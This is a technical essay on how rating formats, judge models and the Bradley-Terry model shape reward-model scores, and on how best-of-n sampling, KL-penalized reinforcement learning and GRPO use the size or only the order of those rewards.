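Coarse scores are the easiest cause to fix. If a judge model assigns 60 percent probability to a 4 and 40 percent to a 5, and outputs a 4, that score looks the same as a 4 it assigned 100 percent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovers the lost information by averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, which gives 4.4 in this example. It also lets the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, before converting back to the original one.

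Wang and colleagues tested this on 10,800 pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Ratings and comparisons conflicted on 23.3 percent of pairs with ordinary five-point scores and on 14.9 percent with the full method. These figures include cases where one format gave a tie and the other picked a winner, so true reversals must be rarer still. More than a third of the original conflicts therefore came from how the researchers recorded the judge's assessments, rather than from inconsistency in the assessments themselves.

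Ties can also make a judge appear to do worse than guessing. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 test cases in which a prompt asks for a certain style and only one of four responses fits it. The language model Qwen2.5-7B identified the better response in 58.2 percent of pairs when it ranked all four together, but in only 43.8 percent when it scored them one at a time. The second figure is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake, so a judge that gives many equal scores can fall below chance without preferring the wrong response. When Zhou and Li took the score from the probability the same model assigned to particular words, its accuracy rose to 66.8 percent, so the printed scores evidently left out some of the model's information about the responses.

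This matters for best-of-N sampling, which keeps only one response. The same judge picked the best of the four responses 36.8 percent of the time from a ranked list and 20 percent of the time from printed scores. Random choice would be right 25 percent of the time.

No format is best for every AI judge, so showing the responses together does not always help. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reports the same kind of test for 13 small judges. On average, they found the best of four responses 17.3 percent of the time with separate scores, 19.7 percent with pairwise comparisons and 21 percent with a ranked list, all below chance. Individual judges differed widely. Mistral-7B did better with a list (30.6 percent) than with scores (7.9 percent), while Qwen3-8B did better with scores (32.2 percent) than with a list (15.3 percent). The paper notes that ranked lists suffer badly from position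 bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

Judges asked to compare two responses can also pick a winner when neither is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of responses both by scoring each response and by choosing the better one. Their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models still picked winners when asked to compare, but on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. For those pairs, the almost equal scores were more accurate than the choice of a winner.

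Some comparisons err in a consistent direction. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote responses to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering while trying to keep their quality the same. In one test, they made one of these changes to a response that a judge had ranked second. Across four judges, the rewritten response overtook its rival in about 35 percent of comparisons, but only 9 percent of cases when the judge scored each response separately.

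In another test, the prompts set three formatting rules that a program could check, and every response obeyed them all. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right answer was always a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the judge, when they scored each one separately. When they compared the two directly, they chose a tie in 2 to 7 percent of cases and often picked the more assertive or wordier response.

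The judges rewarded tone even though the written criterion was about as precise as a criterion can be. But the test favors separate scores, because a judge that gave every response a 7 would pass it perfectly and still be unable to tell good responses from bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B's results on RMGAP show why that is a problem when the responses really differ. Tripathi and colleagues therefore give a reason to distrust comparisons between responses of about equal quality, where a trivial difference can decide the winner.

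### Changing the question put to people

Human experiments are harder to repeat, but two of them show that side-by-side judgment and careful instruction can do more than rearrange the order.

In machine translation, annotators often mark individual errors instead of giving an overall score. They highlight the faulty words, name the type of error and rate its severity. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared marking one translation at a time with marking two translations of the same text side by side. Seeing both made annotators mark errors more consistently across translations, by an average of 40.4 percent for Chinese to English and 35.7 percent for English to German.

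Some of the gain is expected because an annotator who sees the same error twice on one screen can easily mark it the same way both times. But consistency also rose by 20.4 and 18.6 percent for translations that the annotators had not seen next to each other. Practice comparing translations may have given them a steadier standard, which they then applied to everything. Here the side-by-side view seems to have reduced random error without changing what counted as an error. The task probably helped, because annotators had to identify what was wrong with each translation rather than choose the one they liked.

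The second experiment changed what people's choices meant. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and asked which they preferred. Everyone learned the scoring rules beforehand. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

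Even with the rules settled, "better" has two reasonable meanings. One path may collect more points during the segment shown, while the other follows from better decisions and ends closer to the 50-point goal. Training a reward model requires assuming which meaning people use, and the model will learn the wrong rewards if that assumption is false.

The researchers trained one group to compare points collected and another to compare the quality of decisions, and gave a third no special training. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs of paths. All three groups used the same set of pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended meaning. Showing people the relevant quantity for each path, without telling them to use it, also worked. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant in only some settings.

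The format changed which question the participants answered, though their goals stayed the same because they all worked from the same scoring rules. Something similar may have happened with the "peeling" task, where one group seems to have judged which response was more engaging and the other whether each response obeyed the rules.

Training only partly solves the problem. When people learned to compare decisions and then moved to a new game with different rules, the effect disappeared, possibly because they were tired, though the effect of learning to compare points did carry over. Closer conformity to the taught meaning also did not always produce a better reward model. Data from people trained to compare decisions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than data from the untrained group, but data from people trained to compare points gave comparatively poor results. The experiments also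 used paths on a grid with known rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two meanings largely coincide when annotators judge a single chatbot response.

### Telling ties, errors and changed standards apart

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses can conflict because the rating scale was too coarse to show a difference, because an annotator made a random error, or because the format changed what the annotator was looking for. A developer can address the first problem with a finer scale and the second by hiring more annotators. Neither will help with the third, where the developer has to decide which standard the reward model should learn.

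Pairs that tie in the ratings but have a winner in the comparison are the largest source of disagreement in the human data. A second comparison by new annotators would show why. If they choose the same winner far more than half of the time, the responses differ and the rating scale was too coarse to show it. If they split evenly, the first winner was chosen by chance. Offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers would also help, since a single tie button combines them.

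Random error requires a baseline for each format. Two separate panels would rate the responses, and two others would compare them. For every pair of responses, each rating panel supplies a difference between average ratings, and each comparing panel supplies the share of votes for the first response. Call the correlation between the two rating panels *r*₁ and the correlation between the two comparing panels *r*₂. If both formats measure the same thing and differ only in random error, a rating panel and a comparing panel should correlate at about

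√(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

Suppose the rating panels correlate at 0.49 and the comparing panels at 0.64. The expected correlation between formats is then 0.56. If the real figure is close to that, the formats disagree only because both are noisy. If it is 0.28, then even panels large enough to remove all the noise would correlate at only 0.5, and the format must be changing the standard. (Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. It assumes that the panels' errors are independent and that the two measures have a roughly straight-line relationship.)

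Larger panels offer a cruder test of whether opposite winners come from random error or a changed standard. Random error averages out as the panel grows, so if it is the only cause, the share of opposite winners should fall towards zero. A changed standard would leave some opposite winners however many people the developer hired.

Bansal and colleagues' data already allow a rough version of this analysis, because four people rated every response and four others compared every pair. Splitting each group into two panels of two would give both baselines. Panels this small would be noisy, but 500 pairs might be enough to show whether the correlation between formats is much lower than noise alone would make it.

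To find out which standard changed, researchers would need responses that differ in known ways, such as an accurate but dull answer paired with a lively one that contains an error. If people rate the accurate answer higher separately but choose the lively one in comparisons, the format has changed how much weight they give to each quality. The same people should judge in both formats, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between formats. Half should start with each format, with a gap between sessions. A third condition with side-by-side ratings would show whether the change comes from seeing the responses together or from having to choose.

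Even this design would miss annotators who consistently misread the criteria. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" will give a high rating to a warm reply with no useful content, and will also choose it over a brisk, useful one. Because that annotator's ratings and comparisons would agree, researchers would find the problem only by asking what the annotator thinks "helpful" means.

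## What pairwise comparisons say about size

A pairwise comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. A reward model trained only on these comparisons may still score one response 3.2 and another 2.2. The gap reflects how often annotators choose differently, although it looks like a measured distance. Training pushes the two scores far apart when nearly everyone prefers the same response, and pulls them together when the votes split evenly.

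### From choices to scores

The usual formula for turning votes into distances is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that an item's chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths. An item with strength 9 therefore beats an item with strength 1 nine times in ten. Reward models use the natural logarithm of the strength as the score *s*, which turns the rule into

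P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = log( P / (1 − P) ).

| Share of choices that go to A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an assumption about how people choose that leads to the same formula. When a person compares two responses, each one's appeal equals its score plus a random error, and the person picks the more appealing one. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the win rates are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. A score gap therefore measures a difference in appeal relative to the size of people's errors.

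To fit the model, a developer chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual winner of each comparison. If A beat B in 90 of 100 comparisons, the likelihood is P⁹⁰(1 − P)¹⁰, where P is the model's probability that A beats B. This is largest at P = 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. Developers train a reward model in the same way on many pairs at once, adjusting a network to minimize the sum of −log P(winner beats loser).

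With three or more responses, the data can be inconsistent with the model. Suppose 73 percent of annotators choose A over B and 90 percent choose B over C. The score gaps are 1 and 2.2, so A should lead C by 3.2 and win 96 percent of the time. If A wins only 80 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

Pairwise comparisons can be used to estimate the sizes of differences only if annotators sometimes disagree. If everyone always chose A over B and B over C, the data would show the order but not the spacing.

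### What the data determine

The scores have no fixed zero. Because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change how well they fit the training data. For example, the scores would fit equally well if every answer about the sky scored 10 points higher and the scores for answers about tax stayed the same.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that if annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with code. The reward model still gives both of them scores that someone could compare, but any relation between those scores comes from how the network happens to generalize. For a similar reason, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) warns that it is hard to set a trustworthy threshold above which a response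 counts as good.

The unit of the scores is a convention too. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying all the rewards and the noise in people's choices by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Standard training sets the noise to the same size for all prompts. If annotators are twice as noisy on legal questions as on arithmetic, the same difference in quality will look half as large on the legal questions.

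Even the relative sizes of gaps depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99 percent win rate implies a gap 2.1 times as large as a 90 percent win rate does. Under the older Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed errors, the gap is only 1.8 times as large, though the order is the same.

If the noise assumption is right, comparisons determine the gaps between responses to one prompt, but only when the win rates are known. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain just one comparison of any pair. One vote for A is compatible with a win rate of 55 percent or 99.9 percent. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that fitting such labels exactly could push the gaps towards infinity, since a larger gap always makes a single observed win more probable.

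In practice, neural networks tend to give similar responses similar scores. Pairs that resemble each other then act somewhat like repeated votes on one pair, and conflicting votes keep the gap between scores finite. In simulations where they knew the true values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gaps from standard training correlated to some degree with the true gaps. One simulation generated choices from a Bradley-Terry model and another from a different model of decision-making, so the result didn't require the Bradley-Terry formula to be exactly right. In both, however, the simulated people made fewer mistakes as the true gap grew, and it is disputed whether real annotators do the same.

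### Near-unanimous pairs

The largest gaps are the least reliable. If two responses meet 100 times, going from 50 wins to 51 changes the gap by 0.04. Going from 98 to 99 changes it by 0.7, and going from 99 to 100 makes it infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that finite scores exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This condition fails if one response wins every comparison.

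Developers can keep the scores finite by penalizing large ones. When nearly all raters prefer one response to another, the gap between the two scores then depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

These errors also spread to other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows this with three responses. The first beats the second 99 percent of the time, and the second beats the third only 2 percent of the time. Of two reward models trained on these data, one predicts 99.99 percent for the first pair and the other predicts 98.01 percent. Both predict 2 percent for the second pair. For the first response against the third, the model that gave 99.99 percent predicts 99.5 percent, and the other predicts 50 percent. (The paper prints 96 percent instead of 99.5, but its own formula gives 99.5.) A gap of less than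 two percentage points on the first pair has become a gap of about 50 points.

### A typo and a medical error

Even if developers had thousands of votes on every pair and the gaps were perfectly stable, the gaps might still measure the wrong thing. Whitfill and Slocum compare two corrections: one removes an obvious spelling mistake from an otherwise identical answer, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model, which measures how consistently people choose, assigns both improvements the same large gap.

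Two answers that differ by one misspelled word violate the assumption that each response has its own independent error, because they share everything else an annotator might like or dislike. A mood that makes one more appealing does the same for the other, so the errors cancel and annotators almost always choose the correctly spelled answer, even though the difference is trivial.

When responses differ in many ways and people are unsure how to weigh the differences, the model is probably right that a more important difference produces fewer mistakes. Votes can also rank the two kinds of error directly if both occur under one prompt. If people choose safe advice with a typo over dangerous advice without one, they evidently care more about the danger. But the usual data contain no vote that compares a typo in a recipe with dangerous advice in a medical answer.

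A small gap can mislead as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error might split the votes evenly, although most annotators would reject it if they checked. Xing models this as

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B),

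where the values are those people would assign after careful thought, and the default covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. Log odds of 1 could come from a difference of 1 with attention at 1, or a difference of 10 with attention at 0.1. They could also come from no difference at all and a default of 1. More votes would not help to tell these apart.

Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order when the majority picks the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, X is the best of three responses, Y is second and Z is last. At one setting of the example, the votes are as follows.

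| Pair | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% |
| X against Z | 60% |
| Y against Z | 88% |

Annotators usually prefer X to Y and X to Z, but the Bradley-Terry model scores Y highest. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 60 percent for X and 64 percent for Y. Without Z in the data, X would come first. These win rates could arise if X's advantage is accuracy, which few annotators check, while Z has a glaring fault that annotators notice mainly when they compare it with Y.

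These three win rates imply score gaps that don't add up, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. Xing looked for the same inconsistency in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and found more of it than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention would explain this, but so might differences in what visitors want.

### One large gain against two small ones

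Whitfill and Slocum turn the objection about importance into a theorem. A developer has a set of language models that training could produce, and wants the one it likes best overall. The data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and the better response in each pair. The theorem says that no algorithm using only such data can pick the developer's favourite for every possible set of models and every possible preference. (The preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so the developer's view of a model is a sum of values over its responses.)

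The proof needs two models and two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second model is better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because they supply identical data, the algorithm has to give them the same model, and one of them doesn't get the model they prefer.

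Whitfill and Slocum use three prompts to illustrate the problem. Model A fixes a critical medical error, while model B makes minor improvements to spelling and style. The last column below shows their example with one number changed.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the advantage | Value if the medical error is minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
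| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall | | A leads by 99.6 | B leads by 0.1 |

In both columns, A wins one comparison and B wins two. Counting wins therefore selects B, which is right in the last column but badly wrong in the one before it. The Bradley-Terry model also selects B in both columns if each improvement wins 99 percent of its votes, because B then leads by 4.6 + 4.6 − 4.6 = 4.6.

The same paper also shows which missing information matters when choosing between models. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt never changes which model is best, because every model answers the same prompts, so the free constants described earlier are harmless here. But the choice does require a common unit, so that a gap of 1 on a medical question is worth as much as a gap of 1 on a spelling question.

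### Ways round the theorem

The theorem covers every possible preference and every set of models, so it guarantees only that a bad case exists. It doesn't show how often one occurs or how severe it is. Several added assumptions would rule it out.

If one available model gives the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses is enough to find it. Training seldom produces such a model, because improving some answers tends to worsen others. In one training run, Whitfill and Slocum found that loss was higher at the end than at the start for 27 percent of the prompts they tracked. Order is also enough if every improvement matters equally, since the developer can then count wins. Under the weaker assumption that important improvements are equally common among both models' wins, counting wins is reasonable over many prompts but can still pick the wrong model.

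Noise in the comparisons is another possible way to recover size. The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact about which response is better, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats it as one draw from a probability distribution. If that model were true, and the noise were the same size on every prompt, enough repeated votes would reveal every gap in a common unit. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The objections to this approach are the typo example and the lack of repeated votes, which are claims about people and datasets and could matter more in some projects than in others.

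Developers could also ask a different ordinal question, such as whether the medical correction is a bigger improvement than the spelling correction. Kaufmann and colleagues report that ranking comparisons by strength of preference can, under reasonable assumptions, determine the scores up to a change of unit and starting point. Their method infers the ranking from signs such as how quickly an annotator chose, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. A short ranking may still be too coarse. Knowing that the medical correction is the largest of three improvements doesn't show whether it outweighs the other two together, because it is the largest in both columns of the table.

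A single answer about which *set* of improvements is better would settle that example, even though the answer would be purely ordinal. The theorem therefore depends more on each comparison staying within a single prompt than on the answers being ordinal. But comparing whole sets is hard in practice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide which of two full chatbots they prefer.

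### When the raters want different things

The theorem concerns a single developer's preference. Most datasets pool votes from many people, which causes a separate problem. A split vote may mean that everyone finds the choice difficult, or that two groups feel strongly in opposite directions.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 percent of people prefer the first of two options by 1 point, and 30 percent prefer the second by *M* points. Each person votes according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the result for four values of *M*.

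| Strength of the minority's preference (*M*) | Votes for the first option | Fitted lead of the first option | True average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −29.3 |

At *M* = 1 the fitted lead is close to the true average, but by *M* = 3 it has the wrong sign. Beyond *M* = 10 it hardly changes as the minority's preference gets stronger, because people who already vote the same way every time can't vote that way more often. The fitted gap of 0.05 makes people look nearly indifferent, even though none of them are.

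Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general version for scores that are weighted sums of a response's features, when the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The standard fit then averages people's preferences but gives more weight to people whose choices are more variable.

With more than two options, a voting rule determines how the pooled votes order them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives. This rule put Y above X. The result holds for any *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is voting or what instructions they received.

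Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. These users lose little by seeing it, while poorer students lose a great deal by not seeing it. The majority's preference still wins the comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

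Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling still recovers the order of average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild condition on that distribution. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The Pell Grant example does not meet these conditions because the disagreement is concentrated on one topic. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that disagreement is symmetric around the average, and show that a modified training objective then recovers the right order. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real people, their method reduced the share of pairs ordered against the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But the symmetry assumption rules out a small group that cares intensely, and in the 70/30 example with a large *M* their method would still follow the majority.

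Giving extreme preferences less weight may be reasonable. A developer might want each person to count equally however strongly they feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the scores then no longer estimate average benefit.

The same paper shows that hidden context affects real reward models. In an Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

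| Training data | How often the model preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model had no record of which standard each vote had applied, and its scores fell between the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that a response that did well by one standard and badly by the other got a wide range. Judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the failure rate to 13.4 percent, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 percent.

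### How much pooling can cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, even unlimited votes are not enough to identify the response with the highest average value. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how bad the resulting choice can be. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve as little as half the best possible average value.

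They let each person value every response between 0 and 1 and vote by a Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how sharply votes respond to differences in value. If each person casts one vote and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

| β | How often a person chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
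|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because only the occasional mistakes in their votes reflect how much they care.

The proof uses an example in which a minority with strong preferences offsets a nearly indifferent majority. With β = 5, suppose 2.5 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority votes for the special response almost every time, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. Every pair therefore splits 50–50, so the votes don't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average value is about two and a half times as high.

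The standard Bradley-Terry fit has a worse guarantee than this minimum, by a factor of roughly two or more when β is large. Gölz and colleagues show that a different method achieves the minimum by finding a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half of the time. These guarantees concern worst cases built for a proof, and nothing in the paper suggests that typical annotators divide so neatly.

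Knowing who cast each vote would help because, as Gölz and colleagues note, many repeated comparisons from one person would recover that person's values, up to a constant. Assuming that voters fall into a small number of groups can also help. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that if there are exactly two groups and the data cover every pair among at least five items, the win rates nearly always determine both groups' scores.

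Combining people's recovered values still requires a common unit. The distortion calculation provides one by assuming that β is the same for everyone. If it isn't, a careful voter will appear to care more than a careless one who values the responses identically. This is the same problem as the private modulus in the loudness experiments, except that a person's unit now depends on how consistently they vote rather than on which numbers they like to use.

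## When training uses the size of a reward and when only the order

The distances between a reward model's scores rest on assumptions about how people choose, and the size of one unit can differ between prompts. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. The developer can apply Stevens's test here too, by changing all the scores in a way that keeps their order and checking whether the result changes.

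### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling passes the test because it uses only the order of the scores. The developer could even transform the scores differently for each prompt, since the method never compares responses to different prompts.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that makes this explicit. Let *u* be a response's rank among everything the language model might write for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The average quality of the best of *N* responses is

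∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*.

The scores affect the result only through *u*. The factor *N* *u*^(*N*−1) puts most of the weight on the highest ranks. With 64 responses, the winner comes from the top 1 percent about 47 percent of the time, so a reward model's accuracy over all pairs can be a poor guide to the winner's quality. In one simulation, the scores ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly, yet choosing from more responses eventually gave worse results. On public data covering five tasks, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

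### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

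starting probability × exp(reward / β).

Dividing by the sum of this quantity over all responses to the prompt makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three answers about the sky: C (wrong), B (thin) and A (good). The table compares the optimum for several sets of rewards with what best-of-n sampling would return from four responses.

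| Rewards for C, B, A | β | Optimal probabilities of C, B, A | Best of four returns C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 2%, 12%, 87% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 0, 1, 5 | 1 | 1%, 2%, 98% | 1%, 19%, 80% |

Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so doubling both the rewards and β produces the original model. But raising only A's reward from 2 to 5 increases its probability from 67 to 98 percent, even though the order stays the same. Rewards in penalized reinforcement learning are therefore on an interval scale, and β is in the same unit.

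The spacing matters here because of the penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimal model comes to give only the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such results for reinforcement learning in general. Optimal behaviour stays the same under more transformations of the reward than behaviour in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

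Scores from pairwise comparisons can make the optimal policy surprisingly sensitive to small differences between responses. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a reference response 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, training on Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference.

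Wang and colleagues replace each score with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats a reference. The order stays the same, but the factor of ten shrinks to 1.01. Because the transformation is nonlinear, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would no longer cancel, so each prompt needs its own reference. For helpfulness, they set it at a score that about 15 percent of the starting model's responses would exceed. Models trained on the transformed rewards won more comparisons at a given divergence from the starting model, as judged by AI evaluators that were not used in training.

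*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformation that discards the original spacing between rewards. It replaces a response's score with the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, counting a tie as half. C, B and A then get 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, whether their original rewards were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 5. With β = 1/3, training gives them probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent in both cases.

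This is the right reward for a developer who wants the new model's responses to beat the old model's as often as possible for a given penalty. Only the order of responses matters for that goal, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. If the reward is instead the logarithm of this share, penalized training with β = 1/(*N* − 1) has the same effect as choosing the best of *N* samples. Both multiply the probability of a response at rank *u* by *N* *u*^(*N*−1).

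### Gains on one prompt, losses on another

In the formula for the optimum, each prompt has its own solution and prompts never compete. In a real language model they do, because the same parameters produce every response. This may be why loss rose on 27 percent of the prompts that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, even as the overall loss fell. (They used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

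Some of that 27 percent may not reflect competition between prompts. If an annotator picked the wrong response, a model that learns the right preference will have a higher loss on that pair. Loss can also rise because the model becomes overconfident. But where prompts do compete, the sizes of the rewards determine how training trades a gain on one prompt against a drop on another.

This weighing requires the common unit described earlier. If a developer doubles the rewards on prompts about spelling and leaves those on medical prompts unchanged, spelling counts for twice as much in training. The same change would not affect best-of-n sampling.

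### Accurate scores that are too close together

Developers usually stop training long before it reaches the optimum, so its speed matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training extremely slow.

The cause is low *reward variance*, which means that the responses the language model is likely to write all get nearly the same score. The training algorithm makes some of these responses more likely and others less likely according to the differences between their scores, so tiny differences lead to tiny adjustments. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement. This limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times as long.

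Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means a model uses little of its range on the responses that matter. For example, it might score gibberish at −1 and responses C, B and A at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52.

To measure true quality easily, the researchers treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five new reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had ranked, varying how many of the pairs came from the language model they would later train. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The table shows three of the five new reward models and the two versions of the true reward.

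| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

True quality improved significantly more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. Even the unsqueezed true reward did worse than one of the reward models imitating it for the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. The correlation with that gain was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy.

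These correlations come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign means little. Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training, where gains from the imitation rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise as much.

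The best reward model also varied from one language model to another, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to one model's likely responses but nearly equal rewards to another's. Leaderboards that rank reward models by accuracy alone don't capture this. The problem doesn't arise in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its rewards are.

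### Rescaling the rewards for each prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gives the rewards for every prompt the same spread. The language model writes a group of responses to a prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

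| Rewards for C, B, A | Advantages for C, B, A |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 100, 200 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
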